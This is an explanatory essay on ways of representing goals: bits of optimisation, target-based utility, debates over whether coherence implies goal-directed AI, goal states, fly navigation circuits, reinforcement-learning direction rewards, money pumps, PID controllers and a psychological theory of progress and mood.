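An outcome in the best 1/1024 of possible outcomes counts as 10 bits, because 1024 is 2¹⁰, and each additional bit halves that fraction. Suppose the agent on the line ranks the eleven cells by how close they are to cell 7. Ending in cell 7 counts as about 3.5 bits. Ending in cell 6 counts as about 1.9 bits, because three cells (6, 7 and 8) are at least as good.

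Counting outcomes makes sense only if they would all be equally likely without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the fraction with the probability of getting an outcome at least as good by default, for instance if the agent does nothing. If the line sloped so that the agent had a 50% chance of sliding into cell 7 anyway, reaching it would count as only 1 bit.

The measure uses only the order of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes always counts as about 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post's proposed correction is to measure the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding a constant to all utilities changes that share without changing the agent's preferences.

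Measuring every utility from the worst outcome solves that problem but lets an impossible outcome change the score. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, the best contributes two thirds of the expected utility, so achieving it counts as 0.58 bits. Adding a catastrophe worth −97 with zero probability changes the three utilities to 97, 98 and 99. The best then contributes only about a third of the expected utility, and achieving it counts as 1.57 bits. The post leaves open whether a better measure exists.

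None of these versions measures effort. Another comment on the post describes two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts for vastly more bits, even though both are equally easy to press.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

A utility function can also work as a goal predicate with an unknown threshold. Castagnoli and Li Calzi start with amounts of money in a fixed range and a utility function that increases with the amount. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1. It then has the mathematical properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that some random quantity is at most x. If we call the random quantity T, for target, then u(x) = P(T ≤ x), the probability that x meets the target. For a lottery with the uncertain result X,

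E[u(X)] = P(X ≥ T)

provided that X and T are statistically independent. So an agent that maximises expected utility chooses exactly as if it were maximising its chance of meeting the target.

Suppose an agent assigns each outcome x from 0 to 100 the utility u(x) = x/100, which is the probability that x meets a target drawn uniformly from that range. A guaranteed 59 meets the target with probability 0.59, and a coin toss between 100 and 0 meets it with probability 0.5, so the agent prefers the guaranteed 59. If the agent instead knows that the target is 60, its utility is 0 below 60 and 1 from 60 upwards, which is the predicate "x ≥ 60". The guaranteed 59 then has utility 0, while the coin toss has expected utility 0.5, so the agent prefers the coin toss.

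The shape of a utility function then reflects what the agent believes about its target. If u(x) = √x/10, the target is at most 25 with probability one half. A modest sum will probably be enough, so the agent has little reason to gamble for a large one and is risk-averse. If the target is most likely to lie near what the agent already has, the utility curve is S-shaped, so the agent is cautious about gains but gambles to avoid losses. Bordley and LiCalzi note that this is the pattern in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose.

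In some cases the uncertain target is easy to identify. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that a government contractor often has exact specifications to meet, while a firm that sells to the public has to guess what its customers require. In other cases the target is harder to identify. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three possibilities: what the agent would get by walking away from the choice, a minimum that it doesn't know precisely, or a result that would be fair for someone in its position. They admit that none of these fully convinces them.

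Bordley and LiCalzi extend the result to Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. They conclude that an observer can't tell from choices that satisfy Savage's axioms whether an agent is maximising utility or its chance of meeting a target. Similarly, the behaviour of the agent on the line didn't reveal the form of its goal.

The equivalence depends on the target and the result being independent, which they may not be. Suppose an investor needs a return of 8 per cent if inflation is high and 3 per cent if it is low, and thinks each equally likely. One portfolio returns 5 per cent if inflation is low and 2 per cent if it is high, and another returns the reverse. Each has an equal chance of returning 5 or 2 per cent, so any utility function that depends only on the return ranks them equally. Yet the first meets the target half the time, and the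 second never does. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which target and result are independent.

Outcomes with several aspects cause a further difficulty. Suppose someone would enjoy tea or cake, and either alone is nearly as good as both. Tea alone and cake alone each score 0.8, having both scores 1, and having neither scores 0. If these scores were chances of meeting a single target, the target would have to require only tea with probability 0.8 and only cake with probability 0.8, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to more than 1. According to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, a utility function over several attributes can't always take this form or a broader target-based form, though some well-known classes can.

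### Does every behaviour maximise something?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows outcomes to be anything, including sums of money, final positions or whole histories of the world. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour therefore maximises the expectation of some utility function, just as the stone in the field does, so maximising expected utility does not make an agent goal-directed. This is a well-known objection to an inference made by many people who worry about advanced AI. They argue that an agent which departs from expected utility theory will waste resources, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it began, and conclude that capable AI systems will be goal-directed.

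Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), describes a creature that lies on the ground and twitches, with a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. Behaviour that looks wasteful can also serve what an agent wants. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back has not wasted her money if she wanted a trip to Paris. Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), broadly agrees with Shah.

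Grace accepts that the twitching creature is possible but thinks the conclusion is too strong. Even if expected utility theory rules out no behaviour, it can still imply that some behaviours are more likely than others. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the preferences and beliefs it has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that no longer includes mornings. If the program actually contains preferences for money and for better memberships, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is losing money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence. Both the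 program and its makers then have a reason to correct the weights.

Grace expects such corrections to produce a less conflicted version of the same agent. If an agent will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, rather than come to want one peculiar sequence of trades for its own sake. But she doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais problem. Her argument also may not apply to an agent that has nothing like preferences.

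*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the original argument for a pressure towards coherence. That argument needs a theorem showing that an agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than an available alternative, and the paper denies that any theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem certainly doesn't, because it derives a utility function from the axioms without establishing what an agent would lose by violating them. So the case for the pressure has to rest on particular losses, like the extra dollar for the gym.

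Despite this objection, some utility functions are informative. If the program's utility depends only on money and gym access, and more of each is better, no utility function fits what it did, because it could have kept the $5 membership. Yudkowsky makes the demand for predictive help more exact. He requires an ascribed goal to shorten the total description of what the observer sees. Saying that a coin wanted the exact sequence it produced in thirty tosses fails this test, even though it would credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation, because stating that goal takes as long as listing the tosses. Likewise, stating the twitching creature's goal takes as long as listing its twitches.

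### A plan is not the sum of its goals

Even an agent with sensible preferences can't in general score a plan by adding up the value of the goals it achieves. Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* gives the example of someone who wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, which a friend offers to provide if they eat a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle achieves the goal, but it is not a very good plan, because ice cream is much less enjoyable straight after a pickle. Plans also have side effects, which the value of the goal doesn't include.

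Planners for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, find their policies by scoring complete states of the world instead of using goals. Pollock objects that there are far too many states for an agent to do this. If only 300 yes-or-no features of the world mattered, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. He puts the number of elementary particles in the universe at 10⁷⁸. An agent has to use goals to direct its search, starting from a few things it could change for the better, looking for plans that would change them, and then evaluating those plans with their side effects.

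Storing preferences raises the same problem. Ramsey and Savage showed that a rich enough set of preferences determines a utility function, but Pollock stresses that storing a ranking is still impractical. With 150 yes-or-no features that matter, there are about 10⁴⁵ complete combinations to rank. An agent that adds up values needs only about 300 numbers, one for each feature's presence and one for its absence.

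Pollock's solution is for the agent to add the values of individual features by default and store the exceptions. Suppose ice cream is worth 5 and a pickle 0. The agent assumes that the two together are worth 5, unless it has stored a separate entry giving ice cream after a pickle a value of 1. How well this works depends on how much the features interact. Among 150 features there are only 11,175 pairs, so an agent could store an exception for every pair. If the value of each feature depended on all the others together, the agent would again need a list too long to store.

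Adding also requires more than an order. If ice cream ranks third and a walk in the park ranks fifth, we can't tell from this where having both would rank. The utilities given by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem aren't enough either, because their zero is arbitrary. If ice cream is worth 5, a walk 3 and both together 8, we can raise every utility by 10, but then adding ice cream and a walk gives 28, while both together are worth 18. Adding works only if zero means "makes no difference", so that each number measures a change from the same starting point.

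### Which states are there to score?

Pollock assumes a list of features that the agent could score. This list comes from the agent's model of the world. *Values*, an introduction to how agents represent what they want, warns that learning can change this model so much that the old scores no longer apply to anything. This problem is known as an ontological crisis. For instance, a sailor who wants to reach the edge of the world has no obvious way to score voyages after learning that the earth is round.

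Amir and colleagues raise the deeper worry that an agent's goals may determine which states it distinguishes. Someone crossing a busy road needs to track the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to notice which cars are taxis and whether they are free. The idea draws on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, we call many different objects cups because we can drink from all of them.

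*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) defines states in terms of goals. An experience is a sequence of observations and actions. A policy leads to a probability distribution over experiences, because chance plays a part. A goal is a preference order over such distributions, and a *telic state* is the set of all distributions that are equally good for the goal. For example, if someone wants only to reach the park, all six routes there belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass their favourite café form one telic state and the others form another. For telic states not to overlap, "equally good" has to be transitive. Amir and colleagues suggest that when people's choices violate transitivity, it may be because they judge from small random samples of experience.

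They also used the framework to infer goals from behaviour. Rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. The wells differed in how much liquid they gave or how long the rats had to wait. The researchers scored each rat's history by a weighted sum of three features: large over small amounts, short over long delays, and right over left pokes. They then fitted the weights to the rat's choices. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real ones had larger weights on amount and delay, but not on side. But the researchers chose the three features in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how a goal would determine which features to score.

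The general theory has a similar limit because it assumes a fixed set of possible observations and actions. Amir and colleagues concede that this shifts what needs explaining from states to observations and actions. The theory also still involves scoring, since they define a goal as a preference order. They reject only the idea that the list of states is the same whatever the agent wants.

Telic states also can't replace the states an agent uses to choose its steps. Cells 6 and 8 are equally good starting points because each is one step from cell 7 and has the value 1. If the agent treated them as one state, it couldn't know whether to step right or left. Amir and colleagues avoid this by letting the policy depend on the whole sequence of past observations and actions, which distinguishes the two cells as long as the agent can observe where it is.

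## Directional goals: which way to move

An agent can choose its next step from a directional goal, but not from the value of its current cell alone. Directional goals come in at least three kinds, which lead to different behaviour as soon as something pushes the agent off course.

An agent that is *heading for a place* knows where it wants to be and works out the direction from where it is. If the agent is at point s in a plane and the place is at g, the direction is

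u(s) = (g − s) / |g − s|

which is an arrow of length 1 pointing from s to g. On the line of cells, the sign of 7 − s does the same job. The arrow changes as the agent moves, and there is no arrow once it has arrived.

An agent that is *keeping a bearing* uses the same arrow everywhere, such as "north". It has no end point, so it never finishes.

An agent that is *improving locally* wants more of something, such as height or warmth, and moves to a nearby state that has more of it. It stops when no nearby state is better, so an agent seeking height may stop on top of a small hill with a mountain behind it.

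Suppose three walkers set off north, towards a tree 100 metres away. The first wants to reach the tree, the second to keep walking north, and the third to go uphill. A storm then carries them 100 metres east. The first walker turns north-west and walks 141 metres to the tree. The second continues north and passes 100 metres from the tree. The third goes whichever way is uphill from the new position. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, give animal examples of the first two kinds of goal. Fruit bats fly for kilometres to return to the same tree, while dung beetles pick an arbitrary direction and roll their ball of dung along it.

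### How a fly keeps its bearing

Fruit flies can also keep a bearing, and two 2024 studies in *Nature* explain much of how they do it. In both, a fly walked in place on a ball in front of a screen that showed a bright bar. When the fly turned, the bar moved as a distant landmark would. Flies often walk hundreds of body lengths at a steady angle to the bar, although there is nothing to reach. The angle differs from fly to fly.

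To keep a bearing, a fly has to compare the direction it is facing with the direction it wants to go. Mussells Pires and colleagues found a separate group of neurons for each direction. In both groups, the position of the most active neurons represents the angle. The researchers suddenly swung the bar round by 90 degrees, held it there for two seconds and then let the fly control it again. They analysed the trials in which the fly clearly turned back to its old bearing, since its goal had presumably stayed the same. The activity in one group, the EPG neurons, shifted by about 90 degrees with the bar, while the activity in the other, the FC2 neurons, on average stayed where it was.

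This result would also be expected if the fly stored its goal elsewhere and FC2 neurons merely reflected it. The researchers therefore used a laser to activate FC2 neurons at one of two sites, which should represent roughly opposite directions. The flies switched between two bearings that differed by 166 degrees on average. As with changing the 7 in the predicate to a 1, changing the stored goal produced a matching change in behaviour. The bearing for a given site varied between flies, as expected, because each fly's internal compass has its own offset from the outside world.

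The fly still has to turn the two angles into a turn to the left or right. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, model this as a comparison by two populations of cells, one that drives right turns and one that drives left turns. Each receives a copy of the facing direction, shifted by 67.5 degrees one way or the other, and responds most strongly when its copy lines up with the goal. Let e be the angle by which the fly faces to the right of its goal, so that e is negative when it faces to the left. In a simplified version of the model, the responses are

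right-turn cells: 1 + cos(e + 67.5°)

left-turn cells: 1 + cos(e − 67.5°)

If the fly faces 30 degrees to the left of its goal, the right-turn cells respond with 1.79 and the left-turn cells with 0.87, so the fly turns right. If it faces its goal, both groups respond with 1.38 and it goes straight.

The two responses are also equal, at 0.62, when the fly faces exactly away from its goal. A fly with only these cells would turn very slowly in this position and might walk the wrong way for some time. Westeinde and colleagues found that another population, PFL2, is most active when the fly faces this way and makes it turn faster in either direction. Consistent with this, flies turned at least as fast after the scene jumped by 180 degrees as after it jumped by 90.

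The FC2 neurons represent an angle without a distance, but a fly can also use such an angle to reach a place. According to *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, after a fly leaves an odour plume, its FC2 neurons signal the direction of the plume's edge before the fly returns. How the fly updates the stored angle therefore determines whether the angle serves as a bearing or as a way to a place. The goal angle is only one influence on steering. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes a neuron that combines input from the steering cells with signals about smell and temperature.

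### A manager that points and a worker that moves

One part of an artificial agent can set a direction for another part to follow. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a game-playing program with two parts, a *manager* that sets goals and a *worker* that chooses moves. The manager represents the situation at time t as a list of numbers, s_t, which is a point in a space that it learns during training. It gives the worker a direction in that space, g_t, an arrow of length 1.

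The worker's reward for following these directions is

r_t = (1/c) · [cos(s_t − s_{t−1}, g_{t−1}) + … + cos(s_t − s_{t−c}, g_{t−c})]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each of the last c steps (c was ten in the experiments), the formula compares the direction the manager gave at that step with the movement since then. The worker also receives the game's own reward.

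The manager learns only from the game's reward. If the reward after it gives a direction is higher than expected, training shifts that direction towards the way the state moved over the next ten steps, and if the reward is lower, training shifts it away. The manager can therefore learn which changes in state lead to reward without needing information about the actions that produce them.

Vezhnevets and colleagues give two reasons for using directions instead of target positions. The worker can shift the state in some direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and the same direction can be useful from many starting points. For instance, the submarine in the game Seaquest often needs to go up for air, wherever it is.

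They tested this choice by training a version in which the manager gave absolute positions and the worker's reward changed to match, keeping everything else the same. This version learned something, but they describe its performance as significantly inferior. Directions therefore worked better in this design, though we can't tell from this test which of the two reasons was responsible.

A direction in the learned space need not be a direction on the screen, and to someone watching the game, the program seems to be heading for places. When the researchers gave the worker one constant direction for a whole episode of Seaquest, the submarine tended to stay in one part of the playing area. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the manager's directions led towards useful waypoints, including a ladder and a key that other researchers had earlier chosen by hand as subgoals.

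The cosine doesn't depend on distance. A movement of length 0.1 in the right direction adds as much reward as one of length 10, so this part of the reward gives the worker no incentive to move quickly.

### Directions in a space built from travel times

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, use a reward that depends on distance as well as direction. Their aim is for a robot to practise many kinds of movement before anyone gives it a task. A function φ assigns each state a point in a space, usually with only a few dimensions. At the start of each episode the program picks a random vector z, and it then rewards every step from a state s to the next state s′ by

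r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching components of two vectors and adds the results. If z has length 1, the inner product is the distance the agent has moved along z. Moving half a unit along z earns 0.5, moving half a unit against it earns −0.5, and moving at right angles to it earns nothing. The policy takes z as an input, so a single policy can learn to move in every direction.

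The program learns φ and the policy together. It adjusts the policy to earn more reward and adjusts φ so that the movements produced under each z line up with that z. Without a restriction, it could increase the rewards without limit just by stretching the space. Park and colleagues therefore require that

|φ(s) − φ(s′)| ≤ 1

whenever the agent can get from s to s′ in one step. Two states that are n steps apart can then be at most n units apart in the learned space. The program can earn a large total only by using the space for changes that take many steps, such as crossing a room, and not for quick ones, such as bending a knee.

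Park and colleagues compared METRA with eleven earlier methods on five simulated robots and tasks. METRA was the only method that trained a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around using camera images alone. The researchers had coloured the floor so that the images showed each robot's position.

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, learn from recordings of earlier behaviour and separate the two steps. They first train φ so that distances match travel times as closely as possible:

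|φ(s) − φ(g)| = d\*(s, g)

where d\*(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g. They then train a policy with the same inner-product reward as METRA, using random vectors z of length 1. To reach a state g, the agent sets

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / |φ(g) − φ(s)|

This is the formula for heading toward a place, applied in a space where distance represents travel time. An agent that has learned to follow any bearing can therefore reach a particular state by updating its bearing as it goes. METRA's policy can reach goals this way.

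If φ matched travel times exactly and the policy moved exactly as z specified, the agent would take the fastest route to the goal. Park and colleagues prove that the agent still takes this route if no distance is wrong by more than ε_e, no movement differs from the ideal one by more than ε_d, and 4ε_e + ε_d is less than 1.

On the line of cells, φ(s) = s gives an exact match, but in many environments an exact match is impossible. Suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring, so that each is one step from its neighbours and two steps from the room opposite. For an exact match, A and C must be two units apart and B must be one unit from each, which puts B halfway between them. The same is true of D, so B and D must be at the same point, even though they are two steps apart. One-way routes also cause problems, because the distance from s to g in such a space is the same as from g to s.

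These errors matter more on long routes. In a very large maze, a simulated four-legged robot that followed the arrow to the goal scored about 21 out of 100 with one set of recordings and about 22 with another. Park and colleagues then had the program choose a recorded state halfway to the goal, halve the distance twice more to choose two closer states, and head for the nearest of the three. The scores rose to about 59 and 51. This extra planning slightly lowered the scores in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm moved objects.

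Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's training limits step length only on average. Some steps can be longer than 1, so two states can be further apart in the learned space than the number of steps between them. They attribute most of METRA's success instead to mutual information, which here measures how well one can tell from the agent's movements which z it is following. Their own method learns φ more directly from this principle and did about as well as METRA on six control tasks. If they are right, φ doesn't have to measure travel time accurately for rewards of this kind to work.

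METRA also seems to have trouble with more complicated bodies. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a simulated humanoid whose controller sets 69 numbers at every step, and the arms, legs and head moved independently and arbitrarily. The researchers obtained walking, running and punching by starting from 20 recorded human motions, but they could not simply combine these recordings with METRA's reward.

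### Why a closed loop earns nothing

The difficulty appears when we add up METRA's rewards over an episode of T steps without discounting:

(φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) · z + (φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) · z + … + (φ(s_T) − φ(s_{T−1})) · z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z

Each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. On the line of cells, let φ(s) = s and z = 1. An agent that walks straight from cell 3 to cell 7 earns four rewards of 1. An agent that first steps left earns −1 and then five rewards of 1, which also makes 4. An agent that walks to cell 7 and back to cell 3 earns nothing overall. (With discounting, the terms no longer cancel exactly.)

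Many useful movements are cycles. After two walking steps, the body is back in almost the same pose. Rho and colleagues describe the humanoid's state from its own point of view, by the positions and speeds of its body parts, so its states before and after the two steps are practically identical. The rewards over the cycle then add up to zero, whatever z is. An agent can't learn to walk from this reward, because standing still earns just as much.

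Rho and colleagues argue that adding the robot's position in the room to the state doesn't work well either. A body's position can change indefinitely, while its pose can change only within limits, so the agent can get unlimited reward by travelling in different directions and has little reason to learn different ways of moving. Some repetitive movements, such as shaking hands, don't change the body's position.

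Rho and colleagues also considered adding a clock to the state, so that the same pose at two different times would count as two states. Ideally, all states at time 100 would lie 100 units from the centre of the learned space, with each motion extending outwards in its own direction. But if an agent that is still exploring switches between motions in opposite directions around time 100, the states before and after the switch are about 200 units apart, while METRA allows at most 1 unit per step. They found that training became highly unstable.

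METRA's robots learned to walk only because repeating a cycle of leg movements changed their position. The reward can also encourage repetitive movements that produce other kinds of lasting change, but it can't encourage repetition for its own sake.

Rho and colleagues solved this by using a valuation of states as the reward. They trained a function that assigns nearly the same direction to all the states of one recorded motion, and the agent's reward is higher the closer its current state's direction is to that one. A walking agent can receive this reward at every step, however often the cycle repeats. Similarly, when Park and colleagues tested Hilbert representations on arbitrary tasks, they got better results with the reward (φ(s) − φ̄) · z, where φ̄ is the average of φ over the recorded states. This is also a valuation of states, because it rewards the agent for being far out in the direction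 z rather than for moving that way.

### When directions come from a valuation

A reward for movement is closely related to a valuation whenever its sum depends only on the two ends. To make this exact, suppose we assign each step from s to s′ a gain, w(s, s′), which represents how much better the agent's situation becomes. If we trace a step backwards, we count its gain as negative. The gains come from a valuation V if, for every step,

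w(s, s′) = V(s′) − V(s)

Such a valuation exists exactly when the gains add up to zero around every loop. If there is a V, its values cancel around a loop, as METRA's rewards do. Conversely, if the gains add up to zero around every loop, we can give any one state the value 0 and every other state the sum of the gains along some route to it. Two routes to the same state can't give different sums, because going out along one and back along the other would be a loop whose gains don't add up to zero. Choosing which state has the value 0 therefore determines V for all connected states.

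The test has to include loops that the agent couldn't complete. Suppose a one-way street leads from A to B with a gain of 1, and two others lead from A to C and from C to B with gains of 2 and 3. The agent can't drive in a circle on these streets. But B would have to be better than A by 1 to match the direct street and by 5 to match the route through C, so no valuation fits.

METRA's reward always passes the test, with V(s) = φ(s) · z. An agent heading for a place also passes if each step's gain is the reduction in its distance from the place, with V equal to minus the distance. For an agent walking north across a plain, V is how far north it has gone. If the plain is endless, V has no maximum, so this goal has no end point even though it comes from a valuation.

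On a globe, "north" still passes, because latitude is a valuation, but "east" doesn't. Someone who travels east along the equator makes progress for 40,000 kilometres and arrives back at the start. The cosine reward in FeUdal Networks can fail too, because it ignores distance. If c is 1 and the direction stays the same, nine one-unit steps in that direction earn 9 and a single nine-unit step back to the start earns −1, so the loop earns 8 in total.

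The condition is weaker if we only want to know which steps are improvements, not how large they are. With a finite number of states, a valuation that rises with every improvement exists as long as the agent can't return to its starting state by improvements alone. For example, suppose the gain is 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and −1 from C to A. These gains add up to 1 around the loop instead of 0, so no valuation matches them exactly. But the values 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C rise with both improvements.

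If the step from C to A is also better by 1, even this is impossible, because A would have to be better than itself. Such a circle can arise from quite ordinary comparisons. Suppose someone chooses between three flats by size, price and location:

| Flat | Size | Price | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | smallest | middling | best |
| B | middling | cheapest | worst |
| C | largest | dearest | middling |

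B beats A on size and price but loses on location, so moving from A to B improves two counts and worsens one, a net gain of 1. Moving from B to C also gains 1, because C beats B on size and location, and so does moving from C to A, because A beats C on price and location. Someone who always moves to a flat that is better on more counts will go from A to B to C and back to A, gaining 1 with each move.

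### The money pump

The usual objection to such preferences is that other people can exploit them. Suppose an estate agent charges £100 for each move, and our tenant thinks each of the three improvements is worth more than that. After three moves the tenant is back in flat A and £300 poorer, and the estate agent can start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and many take it as evidence that circular preferences are irrational.

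The tenant could escape by looking ahead. Suppose the tenant knows that the estate agent will offer exactly three moves: A to B, then B to C, then C to A. Once in C, the tenant would accept the last offer, so moving from B to C would mean ending up in A. Because the tenant prefers B to A, they pay £100 for the first move and then stay in B. But this tenant no longer just follows the direction of improvement, since they turn down the move from B to C even though it looks like an improvement.

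Another reply is that an agent may value going round in circles. A night guard who walks round a building ends every lap at the same door, but each stretch of the walk is worth doing. Like the traveller who wanted a trip to Paris, the guard loses nothing by returning to the start. The guard's goal is to keep moving round, which no valuation of positions can express.

A valuation of histories can, because it can include the number of laps. Let n be the number of complete laps and let the positions A, B and C add 0, 1 and 2, so that

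V = 3n + position

Every step now raises V by 1, including the step from C back to A, where n goes up by 1 and the position falls from 2 to 0. The loop has disappeared because A after one lap is a different state from A at the start. Adding a clock to the humanoid's state uses the same idea, although it made learning unstable.

This reply is available for any set of gains if the state includes the whole history, so an observer could say that the tenant valued the moves themselves, as with the gym memberships. But the two descriptions imply different choices. A tenant who only wanted a better flat and understood where the moves led would accept an offer to cancel the next three moves and stay in flat A without paying. A guard who wants to patrol the building would refuse an offer to stay at the door, even for the same pay.

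## Set points and models of the desired state

A thermostat set to 20 degrees stores one number, and that number can give us a goal predicate, a valuation or a directional goal. It is a *set point*, a reference state that a controller compares with the present state in order to reduce the difference. Engineers call the difference the *error*,

e = r − y

where r is the set point and y is the measured temperature. In a room at 17 degrees the error is 3. "The error is zero" is a predicate, and here it is false. The size of the error, |e|, gives a valuation if we count smaller errors as better. The sign of e gives a direction, and because it is positive here, the room should get warmer.

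Controllers with the same set point can use different parts of the error. A simple household thermostat uses only the sign and switches the heating fully on or off. A *proportional controller* also uses the size, so it heats harder the colder the room is. The size alone wouldn't indicate which direction to correct in, just as the value alone didn't distinguish cell 6 from cell 8.

The set point doesn't fully determine the valuation either. Seedlings in a greenhouse with a set point of 20 degrees might survive at 23 degrees and die at 17, even though both temperatures are 3 degrees from the set point.

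### Why the room stays too cold

Suppose someone leaves a window open, so that the room loses 2 degrees at every step. A proportional controller adds K × e degrees per step, where K is a number called the gain. With a gain of 0.5 and a room that starts at 20 degrees, this happens:

| Step | Temperature | Error | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 3 | 1.5 |
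| 3 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 16.25 | 3.75 | 1.875 |

The room settles at 16 degrees. The error there is 4, so the heating is 2, which equals the heat lost to the draught. The controller can't hold the room closer to 20, because a smaller error would produce less heating than the draught takes away.

A higher gain shrinks this steady error, which is 2/K. With a gain of 1, the room settles at 18 degrees. With a gain of 2, the error formula predicts 19 degrees, but the room alternates between 18 and 20 forever. *PID Control*, a textbook chapter on the most common type of controller, shows the same trade-off in a simulation. A gain of 1 leaves the output 50 per cent short of the set point, and higher gains bring it closer but make it swing more.

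Engineers remove the steady error by adding an *integral term*, which keeps a running sum of past errors:

heating = K × (e + sum of errors so far / T)

Suppose K is 0.5, T is 5 steps, and the new term is switched on when the room has settled at 16 degrees. The temperature rises to 16.4, then 16.96, then 17.54, and is about 19.7 after ten steps. When the error reaches zero, the sum is 20, so the integral term alone supplies 2 degrees of heating per step.

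*PID Control* gives a short proof of why this works in general. Suppose that the heating and the error both stay constant, and the error isn't zero. The sum then changes at every step, so the heating can't be constant. So if the temperature settles, it must settle at the set point. The proof doesn't guarantee that it will settle, and too strong an integral term can keep it swinging.

The sum now carries information that the set point doesn't, because it has come to match the draught even though nobody told the controller about the window. That information can go out of date. If someone shuts the window, the controller at first goes on adding 2 degrees per step, and the room overshoots. The overshoot is worse if the heater has been running at full power and the room is still too cold, because the errors keep adding to the sum while the heater can't produce any more heat. Engineers call this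 build-up *windup*.

Many controllers have a third term, which uses the error's rate of change. If the error is 3 and falling by 1 per step, it will be about 1 in two steps, so the controller can ease off before the room gets too warm.

### Feeling good about getting closer

In the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier's theory, the rate of change has its own set point. The theory starts from an ordinary feedback loop. *Self-Regulation Processes and Health* (Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues, 2006), a review that Carver and Scheier co-wrote, describes this loop. An input function perceives the present state, a comparator checks it against a reference value, which is the person's goal, and the output function is usually behaviour.

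People have many such loops, and the higher ones set reference values for the lower ones. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might decide to take vitamins, which requires getting the cap off the bottle. Some loops increase a discrepancy instead of reducing it. Their reference value is an "anti-goal", such as a kind of person one doesn't want to become. An anti-goal doesn't specify a direction, since any way of getting further from it will do.

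In Carver and Scheier's theory, a second loop monitors how fast the first one is closing the gap and compares that rate with the rate the person needs. This comparison produces good feelings when the person is progressing faster than they need to and bad feelings when they are progressing more slowly.

Suppose two students each have ten days to write 50 pages, or 5 pages a day. One wrote 10 pages on the first day. The other has written 40 pages with three days left, but now manages only one page a day. The first student has four times as much left to write, but the theory predicts that this student feels better. *Difficulties in Monitoring Progress toward Goals* explains that the early stage of a project can feel good because the rate of progress is high compared with what came before, even though nearly all the work remains.

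To test this, researchers need to separate the rate from the distance, for example by comparing people whose scores have risen to 50 per cent with people whose scores have fallen to that level. In *Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect*, Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002) argue that the rate itself influences how people feel.

The theory also predicts that people who are ahead of schedule will ease off, because a feedback loop corrects deviations in both directions, much as a thermostat turns down the heating in a warm room. Thürmer, Scheier and Carver report supporting experiments in *On the mechanics of goal striving*. People who made more progress than they needed towards one goal then did worse on it and better on an alternative goal. The second experiment indicated that their good mood helped cause the change. But this may depend on the kind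 of good mood. In *How Positive Affect Modulates Proactive Control*, people in a calm, positive mood made less use of cues that helped them prepare for a task, while an excited, positive mood seemed to have the opposite effect.

Mood could also follow the chance of success instead of the rate of progress. *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect* points out that earlier research concentrated on people who didn't know whether they would reach their goal. For them, fast progress is also evidence that they will succeed, so they might feel better because their expected return is higher. Distance from the goal may matter separately. A student who loses ten finished pages is further from the goal but can still write as fast as before, whereas a broken keyboard slows the student without undoing any work. Beck, Scholer and Hughes, in *Divergent effects of distance versus velocity disturbances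 on emotional experiences*, find that these two kinds of setback affect emotions differently.

The theory also has to specify the rate of progress a person needs, which is difficult because many goals, unlike the students', have no deadline to determine it. If someone progresses quickly and still feels bad, we can always suppose that they expected to go faster. The theory is therefore testable only where researchers can establish the expected rate independently.

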